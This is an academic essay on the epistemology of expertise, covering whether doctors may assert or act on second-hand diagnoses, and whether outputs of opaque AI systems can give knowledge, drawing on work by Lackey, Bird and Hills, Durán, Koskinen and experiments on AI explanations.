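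If being an oncologist obliged Matilda to have her own grounds whenever she acted on a diagnosis, she would be wrong to reserve the bed. Lackey could limit the duty to decisions that call for an oncologist's expertise, such as the choice of treatment. But these are usually also the decisions where a mistake would be dangerous, so medical examples can't easily show whether the duty comes from the role or the danger. The essay prize example separates these two factors, but it leaves open whether Josie's fault is epistemic.

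### Whether Matilda does anything wrong

Bird and Hills do not share Lackey's reaction to Matilda, and they describe other doctors whose conduct seems plainly acceptable. One is Mary, a general practitioner whose patient David still feels unwell after a viral infection. She orders blood tests to see whether he is still infected, and the laboratory reports that he is anaemic. She had no other sign of anaemia, so her knowledge is isolated and second-hand, but there seems to be nothing wrong with her telling David that he is anaemic.

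Lackey could reply that Mary isn't expert enough to interpret the blood work herself. So Bird and Hills consider Sarah, a haematologist who has that expertise. Her laboratory analyses the straightforward samples and sends her only the results, but when the data are at all problematic, it sends them to her to interpret. Jonathan's sample is straightforward, and Sarah tells him that he is anaemic. She would have reached the same result by going through the data, but that would have taken valuable time.

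Sarah is hard to fault, but she knows more than Matilda. Because the laboratory hands over the difficult cases, she can infer from a bare result that the data were clear. Suppose, for illustration, that one sample in ten is difficult, and that the laboratory gets 10% of difficult samples wrong but only 0.1% of the others. If it sent bare results for every sample, about 11 in 1,000 would be wrong. Under Sarah's arrangement, only one in 1,000 of the bare results is wrong. Nancy had no such arrangement with Matilda, who can't tell from the bare diagnosis whether the scan was easy to read. Sarah's case supports relying on unexplained outputs when the source can recognise its own difficult cases and hands them over.

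In another of Bird and Hills's examples, Samira, a haematologist, sees in her department's test results that her partner, Hillary, has pernicious anaemia. She knows that the laboratory officer responsible is highly reliable. Lackey's view seems to imply that Samira may tell Hillary as her partner but not as a haematologist. Bird and Hills find this odd, and they add a version in which she speaks in both roles. She would have left a cancer diagnosis for someone else to deliver, because whoever delivers the news should be able to answer questions about treatment, as she can for anaemia.

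This version does less damage to Lackey's argument than it seems to. Samira can answer many of Hillary's questions even though she hasn't seen the data, so she can meet some expectations that Matilda can't. But she can't say what in Hillary's sample supports the diagnosis. If readers don't mind this, they may care more about whether a doctor can help her patient with what comes next than about whether she can justify the diagnosis.

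### Entitlement and entailment

Bird and Hills also argue that Lackey's view has a paradoxical consequence. They assume that if someone is entitled to assert p and knows that p entails q, she is entitled to assert q. Suppose the hospital monitors its specialists, and an administrator has told Matilda that Nancy's diagnoses are highly reliable. This concerns Nancy's record, not oncology, so Lackey's restriction on experts doesn't stop Matilda from repeating it. Matilda can also report what Nancy concluded. She therefore seems entitled to say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer, and that if Nancy knows this, it is true. The assumption would then entitle her to say that Derek has cancer, but on Lackey's view she may not.

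They illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which Derek turns out to be an epistemologist. Matilda agrees with him that Nancy knows he has cancer, that she therefore knows it too, and that whatever people know is true. When he asks again whether he has cancer, she says she isn't in a position to tell him.

Someone who thinks experts need understanding can reject the assumption about entailment. Matilda can vouch for Nancy without understanding Derek's scan, and she won't come to understand it by deducing anything from Nancy's record. If only the statement about Derek's cancer requires understanding, she can be entitled to assert the premises but not the conclusion. This position is consistent, but the conversation is still absurd, because Derek has already learned everything he would have learned from the forbidden sentence.

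The argument is stronger when applied to action. Suppose Matilda may use as a reason the premise that Nancy *knows* Derek has cancer, but not the premise that he has cancer. The first premise obviously entails the second, so it is hard to see which treatments the restriction could rule out. For the restriction to matter, Lackey would have to limit Matilda to a weaker premise, such as that Nancy has diagnosed cancer and is usually right. That premise might support only a further scan. But then the restriction starts to look like a way of making Matilda allow for the chance that Nancy is wrong.

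### The division of labour in science

Bird and Hills give most weight to the fact that scientists constantly rely on results they haven't checked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, briefed the public on deaths, new variants and vaccines. He spoke as an expert, but other people had done most of the analysis. People who write textbooks and systematic reviews also depend on others' findings. If experts shouldn't assert isolated second-hand knowledge, a great deal of good science involves assertions that scientists shouldn't make.

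They also imagine Fabiola, a senior physicist who wants to establish q. One of her teams shows by experiment that p. Another proves that if p then q, by a proof so long that many smaller groups had to check its parts. Fabiola announces all three claims. She could have checked the work herself, but it would have taken weeks, and she would quite likely have been less reliable than her teams.

That last point matters for acting as well as for asserting. Suppose that a team is right 99% of the time and Fabiola alone is right 95% of the time. If she follows her own verdict whenever the two differ, she always ends up with her own verdict, so her accuracy falls from 99% to 95%. She would do better to use her check to find questions to ask the team. A duty to have one's own grounds can lead to worse decisions if the agent gives those grounds too much weight.

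Bird and Hills consider the reply that scientists fall short of an epistemic ideal because doing so is quicker. They answer that dividing the work is itself epistemically rational. This is persuasive, but some of their examples involve more than bare conclusions. Fabiola devised the project, and her team leaders tell her how they tested the new experimental techniques and checked the proof. Whitty could presumably have said a lot about how epidemiologists estimate infections. Lackey might think some of this makes Fabiola's and Whitty's knowledge less isolated than Matilda's.

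Bird and Hills limit their conclusion to science and medicine. They allow that in ethics and aesthetics it may be important for people to reach their own judgments. Bird, unlike Hills, thinks that knowing something is always enough to put someone in an epistemic position to assert it.

### What Derek has a right to expect

Even readers who object to Matilda's conduct may be responding to something other than her evidence. Benton notes that when Derek goes to see her, he might want the opinion of any competent oncologist or hers in particular. If Nancy is an oncologist and Derek would be happy with any expert's opinion, he gets what he came for. If he wants Matilda's own opinion, she misleads him by appearing to give it. If Nancy is a student, Matilda misleads him whichever he wants.

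Benton thinks that Lackey needs different assumptions for different cases. Readers who assume that patients want this particular doctor's opinion will object to Matilda, but they should also object to Sebastian, the paediatrician who tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism though he doubts it. Lackey approves of Sebastian, so she seems to need readers to assume that any sound expert opinion will do in his case but not in Matilda's.

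Benton's main argument uses a variant of the case in which Nancy sits in on the appointment. Matilda still has only the diagnosis when she tells Derek that he has cancer, but Nancy is there to answer his questions. Benton thinks nothing is epistemically wrong with what Matilda says in this version. Her evidence is the same as in the original case, so he concludes that it wasn't the problem there.

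A defender of Lackey could say that Matilda now speaks for both doctors. Benton replies that she could do this without Nancy in the room, by telling Derek that she has talked to her colleague and that *they* are sorry to give him the news. He considers it more promising to say that an expert may assert p only if she knows p and has good reason to believe that somebody with better grounds can explain it to the hearer there and then. This rule fits all his cases, but it allows Matilda to speak with only isolated second-hand knowledge, which is inconsistent with Lackey's explanation of the cases. He also thinks the rule is too demanding, since Matilda could tell Derek that the diagnosis is not in doubt and arrange another appointment to go through the results.

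Bird and Hills give a similar account of Smith, the negligent NASA manager. They compare him with Jones, who tells a committee about the dangers of O-rings in a proposed nuclear plant and cites the Challenger disaster, which she knows about only from colleagues. They also describe Smythe, whom the committee calls from the audience when its intended witness falls ill. Smythe can only repeat what that witness told him and vouch for the witness's thoroughness. All three experts give the same bare explanation of the disaster, but only Smith seems to cheat the committee, because it had invited him in advance to use his expertise on that question. Bird and Hills wonder whether Lackey's reaction to Matilda comes more readily to people who pay for a particular specialist than to people who, like themselves, use a national health service.

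Bird and Hills add that Smith leaves the committee worse off in another way. His credentials show that he is reliable when he uses his technical skill, but not that he is good at deciding whom to believe. If he repeats what a co-worker told him, the committee may come to know why the shuttle was lost without being able to know that it knows. Bird and Hills don't think this means Smith has broken an epistemic duty, because Jones and Smythe leave their hearers in the same position. But being unable to know that one knows is a real loss to anyone who has to decide how far to trust the result.

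None of these expectations applies when Matilda acts without telling anyone. Having a colleague nearby who can explain the result makes it easier to excuse an unexplained statement, but it makes an unexplained treatment harder to excuse. Suppose Matilda starts Derek on a dangerous treatment while Nancy is standing beside her, and doesn't ask Nancy any questions. This seems worse than starting the treatment when Nancy is out of reach, because a short conversation might have revealed a mistake. Matilda is then much like Brown's surgeon, who ought to read the notes in front of her.

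### Meeting the norm and still deserving criticism

Part of this dispute rests on the assumption that an agent who deserves epistemic criticism must have broken an epistemic norm. Lackey defended this assumption in an earlier paper on assertion. She compared speakers to a quarterback who loses a contact lens and can't tell whether he has crossed the line of scrimmage. He gets a penalty if he crosses it before he throws, but not if he stays behind it by sheer luck. She concluded that there is no second standard for judging a speaker as a speaker.

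Boyd rejects this conclusion in *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism*. He argues that people who assert p or treat it as a reason for acting are open to two epistemic evaluations. One concerns whether they have followed the norm, and the other concerns how strong their epistemic position is on whether they have followed it. He gives the example of a basketball player whose team is two points behind with 20 seconds left, while the other side has the ball and can run down the clock. The player breaks a rule but plays well if he commits a foul, and people can rightly criticise him as a basketball player if he doesn't, even though he breaks no rule.

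Boyd mostly uses the distinction to defend people who break the knowledge norm without being able to tell. He argues that every plausible rival norm will need it too. On Gerken's account, for example, the warrant an agent needs depends partly on what else she could do. An agent may have good reason to think she has considered all her options even though there is another she has no way of knowing about. She then breaks Gerken's norm through no fault of her own.

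The distinction also applies to people who meet a norm but still seem to deserve criticism. Boyd refers to Keith Lehrer's example of a man with a device in his head that reliably gives him true beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea why he has them. If reliability is all that justification requires, the man's beliefs are justified, but it still seems improper for him to act on them. A defender of a simple reliability norm could say that the man meets the norm but deserves criticism because he has no particular reason to think his beliefs are true. Someone who knows p from an instrument whose reliability she has never considered could deserve the same criticism.

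Matilda doesn't fit this pattern very well. She does well by Boyd's second standard, because she has good reason to think that Nancy is reliable, and so good reason to think that she herself knows the diagnosis. Her critics object that she can't explain the diagnosis, which is a different shortcoming. Boyd's distinction still weakens Lackey's argument, however, because the fact that people can criticise Matilda's grounds no longer shows that she has broken the norm.

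Another objection, from Jonathan Kvanvig, is that a theory with two standards can't tell people what to do. Boyd answers that someone who asks for advice wants to know whether her epistemic position is good enough for the claim itself, so only the first standard matters. Suppose Matilda asks whether she should start treatment on Nancy's word. If she meets the norm, Boyd would answer that her epistemic position is good enough. But most people would tell her to call Nancy first. A defender of the knowledge norm can agree that she should call, for the practical reason that a call takes a minute and a mistake could be disastrous. That is a better defence than saying that Matilda complies with the norm in a way that deserves criticism.

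### How an experiment could help

These philosophers rely heavily on their own reactions to the same few examples, and they disagree about them. Experimental philosophers have studied whether people think a speaker may assert something that is reasonable but false. There seems to be no published experiment on whether people think an expert may assert or act on isolated second-hand knowledge.

A useful experiment would give each participant one version of Matilda's case and ask separately whether she knows the diagnosis, whether her information is good enough, and whether she treats Derek badly in some other way. Her source should be a junior doctor, so that the diagnosis could be supported further. The table shows the answers we would expect on each view when Matilda tells Derek the diagnosis, assuming he would accept any competent doctor's opinion.

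| Is Matilda's information good enough? | Junior doctor's bare diagnosis | Chief physician's bare diagnosis | Junior doctor's diagnosis with the findings | Junior doctor's bare diagnosis, junior doctor present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simion | No | Yes | Only if the findings add enough support | No |
| Bird and Hills | Yes, if she knows | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she knows |
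| Benton | Yes, if she knows | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she knows |

The chief physician's bare diagnosis is the best test of whether people want more support or a different kind of support. The experimenters would need about 170 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% approval at the 5% significance level. Adding four versions in which Matilda treats Derek without telling him anything would bring the total to about 1,360 people.

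Three additions would test particular claims. Matilda could admit that she hasn't seen the scans. Lackey thinks this wouldn't remove the fault, but Benton thinks it would. In a variant that Benton suggests, Matilda could tell Derek that he does *not* have cancer. A false all-clear could be fatal, so if people object only to the bad news, they are probably thinking about how doctors should break it. The experimenters could also describe the hospital as either private or public, to test Bird and Hills's guess about their own reactions.

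## Whether the output of an opaque system can be known

Nancy could have told Matilda what the scan showed if they had had more time, but many computer systems now produce diagnoses and forecasts that nobody, including their builders, can fully explain. If such results never give knowledge, the sufficiency claim does not apply to them. Under the necessity claim, nobody may then treat them as reasons for acting, however often they are right.

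### Reliability without reasons

Before presenting Norman, the clairvoyant in his case against externalism, BonJour discussed easier cases. In one, Samantha, also a reliable clairvoyant, continues to believe that the President is in New York despite strong evidence that he is in Washington. An externalist can say that this evidence is a defeater. Norman has no evidence on either side, so the externalist can't give the same reply about him. BonJour still thinks Norman's belief is irrational, because its truth is an accident from Norman's own point of view.

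BonJour also asked what Norman should do. Suppose Norman has good but inconclusive ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago. He must stake a large sum, or even his life, on either that belief or his belief about where the President is. BonJour thinks it would be more reasonable to bet on the Attorney General. But if reliability is enough for knowledge, Norman knows where the President is, and he would be right to bet on a belief that falls short of knowledge instead. An externalist who agrees about the bet has to explain why Norman should not act on what he knows. Appealing to the high stakes does not help much, since the Attorney General still seems the more reasonable bet when Norman stakes only a pound.

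Keith Lehrer imagines a man, Mr Truetemp, with a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. A surgeon implanted it without his knowledge, and he has never compared his thoughts with a thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denies that he knows it, because Truetemp has no way of telling that his information is correct.

Readers' reactions to this case are not very stable. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly had it.

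Suppose instead that the surgeon tells Truetemp about the implant and shows him a year of readings that match a thermometer's. It is hard to deny that he now knows the temperature, even though he still has no idea how the device works. So the original case suggests that a person needs a reason to trust the source of a belief, but not that he needs to understand how the source works. A doctor who has read a validation study of an AI system is like the informed Truetemp, while one who finds an unlabelled risk score in a patient's file is closer to the original.

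### What makes a system opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter to whether its result is right. The potassium analyser is opaque to the doctor but may not be to the engineer who designed it. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all those elements. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) places many AI applications in this category because their computations are too fast and complex for any human to grasp fully.

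Whether opacity matters may depend on how hard it would be to remove. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) paraphrases Humphreys as concerned with whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps *in time*. On this view, the ignorance is partly practical, and one can weigh the benefit of the output against the time and effort needed to examine the steps. The post also points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense, and sometimes to themselves.

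The user of an opaque system can have their own grounds for believing its output, since the doctor can still look at the patient's heart tracing. Transparency does not guarantee such grounds, because a clerk may understand every line of a program that looks up answers in a table without knowing whether the table is correct.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain how people can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations they can't survey. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine learning. On his view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. He uses "true" loosely, to include results that are adequate for their purpose. He contrasts this with the view that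 she is justified only if someone has shown how the algorithm reached the output and she has reason to believe that account.

Durán relies on what he calls reliability indicators, which are methods, measurements and practices that give people grounds to consider an algorithm reliable. He sorts them into three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | What it covers | One of Durán's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, validation against real data, the history of the methods used | Inadequate testing and poor error handling counted against Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses |
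| Scientific practice | Experts' knowledge, and established theory built into the algorithm | BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, links diseases, genes and drugs in ways that draw on existing biology |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication and testing by other researchers | Scientists disputed whether a drug BenevolentAI had picked out for COVID-19 was safe for patients with weak immune systems |

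Durán's main argument for wanting more than accuracy concerns a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported a score of 0.954 on a standard measure of performance. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not just memorised the pictures. Durán argues that the network's output did not justify them in believing that anyone was a criminal, because the network had no connection with what researchers know about crime.

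His verdict seems right, but an ordinary concern about reliability explains much of it. The score of 0.954 is the area under a curve, which gives the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen convict's photograph above a randomly chosen non-convict's. Durán treats it as the share of faces the network classifies correctly, which is a different quantity. But suppose the network did classify 95% of each group correctly, and that one passer-by in a hundred has a conviction. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 with convictions and 495 of the others, so only 16% of the people flagged would be convicts. The photographs of the two groups may also have come from different places, so the network might have learned to recognise a style of photograph. Background knowledge about crime helps because it leads people to look for faults like these.

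Another of Durán's examples shows how an accurate output can lead to the wrong decision. A network that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia rated people with asthma as low risk. This was statistically correct because these patients received different care. A doctor who took the rating as a reason to send them home would remove the care that kept their risk low. She could know that patients like hers usually do well without knowing that her patient would do well at home.

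A system can also be reliable in one place and less reliable in another. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had done well in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgments. This is a reason not to assume that Watson's American record holds for Danish patients, though it doesn't by itself show that Watson was wrong. A record can go out of date even within one hospital. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes "update opacity", where users can't tell how an update has changed a system. A doctor who has built up a record of the analyser's false alarms may have to start counting again after a software update.

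It isn't clear what computational reliabilism requires of the user. If the indicators only have to exist, a doctor who has never heard of them is justified, but she is then in much the same position as Norman. If she has to know about them, they are reasons for trusting the source, and many internalists could accept the theory. Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023) distinguishes the theory from ordinary process reliabilism because it looks for indicators that machine learning is reliable instead of assuming that it is. This suggests that somebody has to find them, though perhaps not each user. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) goes further and requires a physician to hold a well-grounded belief that a system is trustworthy before she uses its predictions. Alston would ask why she needs a justified belief about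 the system as well as one about the patient. Norman's bet suggests an answer, since without any reason to trust the system she can't tell which of her beliefs to stake something on.

A justified belief is also not always enough to permit acting on it. "Most of the time", taken literally, could mean 60% of the time, which is too low when a mistake would do far more harm than success would do good. Holm (2023) compares two views of when a doctor may use an opaque output. On what he calls the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, which he defends, the doctor must also have access to an explanation of why the system produced the output.

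### The breast cancer argument

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that even good evidence of reliability can leave a doctor without knowledge. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. The system functions reliably, and the doctor has evidence that it does, but it is opaque to him.
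2. AI systems can malfunction.
3. The doctor has no way to check whether this output is correct.
4. The stakes are high.
5. So, relative to his perspective, his belief about the patient's risk could easily be false, and he is lucky if it is true.
6. Knowledge is incompatible with this kind of luck.
7. So he does not know what the patient's risk is.

The sixth step relies on the idea that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Audrey's belief that she has repaid her ten dollars is unsafe because she was surrounded by counterfeit bills. The doctor's belief, though, may well meet the ordinary version of this condition. If the system is working properly and was never close to malfunctioning, his belief could not easily have been false, whether or not he can tell. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use a version they call Safety* and apply it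 relative to the doctor's perspective.

This makes the argument resemble BonJour's complaint about Norman, but it is more ambitious, because Norman had no evidence that he was reliable, while the doctor has evidence that the system is. The possibility of a malfunction has to outweigh that evidence, and it is hard to see why it should if malfunctions are rare. One answer is that the doctor's evidence is purely statistical. The man with the lottery ticket also has strong statistical evidence that he will lose, but he doesn't seem to know it. Perhaps the doctor likewise knows only that the system is *probably* right about this patient.

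The fourth step is puzzling, because how easily a belief could be false does not depend on how much harm the error would do. The stakes could matter only by changing how remote an error has to be before the doctor may ignore it, and that relies on Fantl and McGrath's controversial view that stakes affect knowledge. Without that view, the argument seems to apply equally to a system that predicts which patients will be late for their appointments.

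### Colleagues and laboratory analysers

The argument may also prove too much. Matilda can't see into Nancy's mind, Nancy sometimes makes mistakes, there is no time to check, and a great deal is at stake for Derek. So if the doctor with the AI prediction does not know, it seems that Matilda doesn't either, and nor does a doctor who has to treat a failing heart on a single potassium reading. Anderson would welcome the result about Matilda, but someone who thinks doctors often know what laboratories and colleagues tell them will want to find a difference between these cases and the AI prediction.

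The best candidate is what the doctor can do to detect a mistake.

| Source | How it might go wrong | What the doctor can do before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium analyser | Burst red cells in the sample | Take fresh blood, look at the heart tracing |
| Colleague with a diagnosis | Misreads the scan | Ask her questions, look at the scan |
| Opaque recurrence model | Responds to some irrelevant feature of the patient's data | Compare the prediction with her own rough estimate |

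A prediction of risk is particularly hard to check, even afterwards, whereas a false potassium reading usually comes to light as soon as someone repeats the test. Suppose a model gives each of 100 hospital patients a 10% risk of their cancer returning, but one patient's real risk is 40%. If her cancer returns, nobody will be surprised, because it will return in about ten of the others as well. If it doesn't, the prediction will look correct. The hospital can discover that the model is wrong about patients in general, but it may never learn that the model was wrong about her.

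The argument is strongest when it relies on the third step, the doctor's inability to check. Opacity only partly explains that inability, by removing one way of checking. The laboratory that serves Bird and Hills's haematologist is just as opaque when it sends her a bare result, but she can rely on it because it hands over the difficult cases. An opaque model that also handed over difficult cases might give knowledge too. In an emergency, however, a doctor may be unable to check anyone, and she is then no better off with a human source.

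The doctor's choice of treatment depends less than one might expect on whether he can know that the patient's risk is low. Even if he can't, he can know that the system rates it as low and that such ratings are usually right, and Hawthorne and Stanley allow him to reason from that. On the probability view, a malfunction is one more way for the rating to be wrong. Suppose that "low risk" ratings are correct 95% of the time when the system works, and that it malfunctions in one case in 200 and is then always wrong. The probability that a rating is correct falls from 0.95 to about 0.945, which would change very few decisions.

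### Testimony or an instrument reading

The comparison with colleagues and analysers also raises the question of whether believing an AI system is more like believing a person or reading a dial. Sanford Goldberg has argued that the two differ in what we have to assess. When a hearer believes a speaker, the quality of her belief depends partly on how well the speaker formed his own. A clock has no beliefs to evaluate, so we assess only how well the user relies on it. Ernest Sosa, by contrast, treats knowledge from instruments and from testimony as closely parallel, since both depend on a source that reliably delivers truths.

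Some rules for testimony would be too generous for machines. Non-reductionists give a hearer a presumptive right to believe what she is told, but few people would extend this right to the reading of an unfamiliar meter. If a chatbot's answer counts as testimony, its user could claim the presumption. Lackey's example of the aliens' notebook, which also seemed to be in fluent English, is a reason for caution. Whether the answer counts as testimony matters less to reductionists, because they require positive reasons for belief either way.

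Whether the output counts as testimony also affects whether Derek can reasonably complain of being misled. He can resent a doctor who misleads him, but it makes little sense to resent a thermometer. On a common view of testimony, a speaker vouches for what he says and so takes some responsibility for its truth. An AI system can produce a sentence of the same form without anyone vouching for it.

Freiman (2024) proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that meet three conditions: the content is a proposition, the technology generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and people experience it as similar to something a human might produce. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), Freiman argues that neither of the traditional categories fits. The analysis of instruments focuses on how people perceive signs, which suits a needle on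 a dial better than a paragraph of advice. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) also criticizes both categories, and proposes classifying the beliefs by something other than the AI's properties.

The category of AI-testimony is useful for description, but it doesn't settle what a user needs in order to know something from an output. By these conditions, a chatbot that invents its answers and one that looks them up in a good encyclopaedia both produce AI-testimony. The analyser's printout might fail the third condition, but it can still give the doctor excellent reason to believe that the potassium is high.

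Some writers think language models have a deeper defect. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they produce convincing answers without any of the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. On this account, a model distinguishes only between more and less likely continuations of a text. The user gets an answer without having judged it, which is a problem even when the answer is accurate.

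The description fits some systems better than others. A model that writes a program, runs it and changes its answer when the result is wrong has tested a claim in at least one ordinary sense. Even if no model has beliefs, its users may still gain knowledge from it. Lackey's creationist teacher can give her pupils knowledge without believing what she tells them. A defender of the criticism could reply that the teacher's lesson comes from scientists who formed and tested the belief. Much of what a language model gets right also comes from people who knew it, though the model may combine their claims into one that nobody has tested.

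### Trust in experts and the question of responsibility

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that we should compare opaque systems with specialists rather than with ordinary people. Much of the debate asks whether we hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than ordinary people, who can usually explain their decisions in terms that others understand. Specialists cannot always do this. A family may leave home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane, though the forecasters could not make their reasoning fully clear to someone without their training. We think the family reasonable, even with a great deal at stake. Ross suggests that transparency is mostly a means of establishing that a process deserves trust, and that other means might do as well.

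The example of relying on a meteorologist is a good reply to the view that a person can never properly rely on reasoning she can't follow. But a meteorologist's reasoning is opaque only to laypeople. Other meteorologists can follow and criticise it, and the layperson benefits from this even if she never hears about it. Hardwig said that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. If an AI system is essentially opaque, the chain may end with the system instead of such a person.

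Koskinen's objection centres on this. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they aren't competent to check, and trust them to be honest and careful. The scientific community supports that trust with training, peer review and records that others can inspect. Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance because only someone we trust can betray us. Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but on the accepted view they may do so only if someone trustworthy understands the instruments and takes responsibility for them. No such person exists for an essentially opaque AI application, and the application can't take responsibility itself, so scientists rely on it blindly.

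Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents, for example, are usually liable for the damage a three-year-old does, even though they can't fully explain the child's behaviour. Peters adds that researchers don't fully understand their own thinking, as Koskinen accepts, so no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions if that required full understanding.

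The point about researchers is persuasive. The example of the child is less so, because a parent's liability for a broken window has no bearing on whether to believe what the child reports. And developers can control a system "so that it is reliable" only if they can establish that it *is* reliable, for which they need the indicators that Durán describes. Peters mentions several of them, including validation, robustness tests and a history of successful use.

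Koskinen also argues that scientific claims need a public justification which others can examine. Peters answers that the reasons researchers give are often rationalisations after the fact, and that software can produce similar accounts of an opaque model's outputs. But a rationalisation can still be a good argument. If a scientist believes a theorem because of a dream and then writes down a valid proof, the proof justifies the theorem whatever caused her belief. An AI system that supplies a proof or a set of measurements likewise gives other people something to assess, while one that supplies only a score does not. In a second reply to Koskinen, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters maintains against her that developers can be epistemically responsible for opaque processing, and adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable in purely human science as well.

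Peters also notes that scientists can use opaque systems as a source of ideas, since it rarely matters where a hypothesis came from if there is independent evidence for it. This seems the best way to understand BenevolentAI's success. Its system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other scientists raised objections, and further laboratory work supported the proposal. By then, researchers had independent grounds for it, so we can learn little from the case about whether the output alone could have given them knowledge.

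Koskinen's objection applies to science as a shared enterprise, and it need not stop an individual from knowing something. A person can learn the time from a clock even if its maker is dead and nobody in town could repair it. It matters that nobody understands the mechanism when the clock no longer matches the church bell, because nobody can then check the clock for a fault.

### How much to defer

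Philosophers who think that people can learn from opaque systems still disagree about how far to defer to them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports Hauswald's argument that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because the differences in knowledge and patterns of deference between people and AI resemble those between people and human authorities. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* compares AI to the stethoscope, X-ray machine and MRI scanner, which extend what a doctor can find out but leave the judgment to her.

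In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange defends the total-evidence account and argues that an output should not replace the user's own reasons, partly because AI systems often give no sign that they have failed. A doctor who relies on the output alone ignores anything she knows about the patient that might have alerted her to a malfunction.

The total-evidence account is harder to follow when the system is opaque. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of recurrence at 10%, and the doctor has noticed something about the tumour that doubles the odds. If the model's estimate does not already reflect it, the risk is about 18%. If it does, the risk is still 10%, and adjusting the figure would count the same evidence twice. To decide between these figures, the doctor needs to know what information the model used, though not everything about how it works.

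Users may also look for signs of reliability in the output itself. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes uninformed deference, when users accept the output because that is easiest, from deference informed by reliable signals and deference misinformed by misleading ones. According to the paper, misinformed deference is especially damaging because a user can pay careful attention to the signals and still go wrong. For example, a language model may label an answer 90% certain when the number is only a by-product of how it generates text. Counting how many answers with that label are correct can reveal the error. If only 700 of 1,000 are, a user who relies on the label will act on a probability of 0.9 when she should be using 0.7.

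## What an explanation adds

A doctor who asks why a model rates her patient as high risk may want to know whether to believe the rating. For that purpose, a good explanation helps her treat the patient correctly. She may also want an explanation to give the patient, who can reasonably expect reasons even if the rating is right. She may need a different explanation for each purpose. A list of findings she can check against the patient's notes may help her decide, even if the model reached its rating in some other way. But a patient who asks why the hospital moved him down a waiting list wants to know the real reason.

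### Whether explanations prevent mistakes

Ideally, an explanation would make people more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. Experiments have found the first effect more often than the second. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were favourable, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

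Sunnie Kim and colleagues found much the same with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which included an experiment with 308 participants. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent.

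Accepting more advice can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor choosing between two diagnoses follows a system's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, and that explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points. If the system is right in 90% of cases, her accuracy rises from 78% to 86%. If it is right in only 40%, her accuracy falls from 68% to 66%. The explanations have made her trust the system more without helping her tell good advice from bad. Being told how accurate the system was would have given her a better reason to trust it more.

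In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

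| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost because of the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

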